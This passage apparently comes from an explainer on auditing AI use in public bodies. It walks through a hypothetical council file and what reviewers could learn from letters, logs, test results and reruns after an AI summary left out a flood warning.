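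### The council's file

Suppose the council had combined several of these safeguards and kept a file on its consultation. The table lists what a reviewer could learn from each item after the street flooded.

| Item in the file | What a reviewer could detect | What the reviewer could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 letters, numbered on arrival | The flood warning and any gap in the numbering | Problems that no resident wrote about |
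| A note of the system's purpose and the staff's role | Whether staff used it for something nobody had approved | Whether councillors treated the summary as more than advice |
| Test results from before its first use | How often it missed rare warnings in the tests | Whether it would miss this one |
| The instruction, settings and model version | The request for only five themes | Any instruction typed into a private chatbot |
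| A list of every letter and its themes | The clinic letters filed under parking | Whether "parking" was the best reading |
| The system's draft and each later edit | Whether the system or an officer removed a point | An officer's unrecorded reasons for an edit |
| Councillors' questions, dated before they saw the summary | Whether the summary left one of their questions unanswered | Questions they thought of but didn't write down |
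| A log of which letters councillors opened | Whether anyone looked behind the themes | Whether they read with any care |
| The vendor's contract and change log | An update just before the consultation, and limits on inspection | Changes that the vendor didn't report |
| The named officer and the stated reasons for the closure | Whom to question, and what the council said it relied on | Whether those reasons were the real ones |

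The reviewer would find the flood letter within seconds by searching for "flood", because by then everyone would know what to look for. The list of themes might show that the system had filed it under "traffic". To find out whether the omission was bad luck, the reviewer could repeat the original instruction ten times, if the council still had access to the same model. If the warning appeared in four of the ten summaries, chance played a part in its absence from the original summary. If it appeared only when the reviewer also asked for unusual comments, the original instruction would be the more likely cause.

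The test results would help show whether the council should have expected this. Before buying the system, staff could have hidden 20 serious warnings in old consultations and counted how many reached the summary. Even a perfect result wouldn't prove the system reliable, because a system that misses 14% of such warnings would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. But if the system had caught only 12 and the council had bought it anyway, without arranging for anyone to look for rare comments, the committee could question the buyers about that specific decision.

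The clinic letters would be harder to judge. The reviewer could rerun the job with "disabled access" as a heading and might find that most of the 300 letters moved there. That would show that the letters supported a reading councillors hadn't seen. If a councillor had written beforehand, "Will disabled people still be able to reach the clinic?", the reviewer could also ask why nobody noticed that the summary didn't answer her question.

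None of this would establish how the councillors would have voted with a different summary, and any account they gave later could be influenced by knowing about the flood.

Producing the file would require reading a sample of 200 letters and the 180 without a theme, which would take under 13 hours, about a tenth of the time needed to read every letter. Software could create most of the logs automatically. The letters contain details such as when a resident takes her mother to the clinic, so the council would also have to restrict who could see them.

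A complete file could be too long for a busy committee. Caputo suggests that overseers use AI to query large records, which would be faster than reading them. If the committee asked the same model for a summary of the file, the summary could leave out the flood letter again. The committee would do better to ask for every letter that mentions a danger on the diversion route, and then read those letters.
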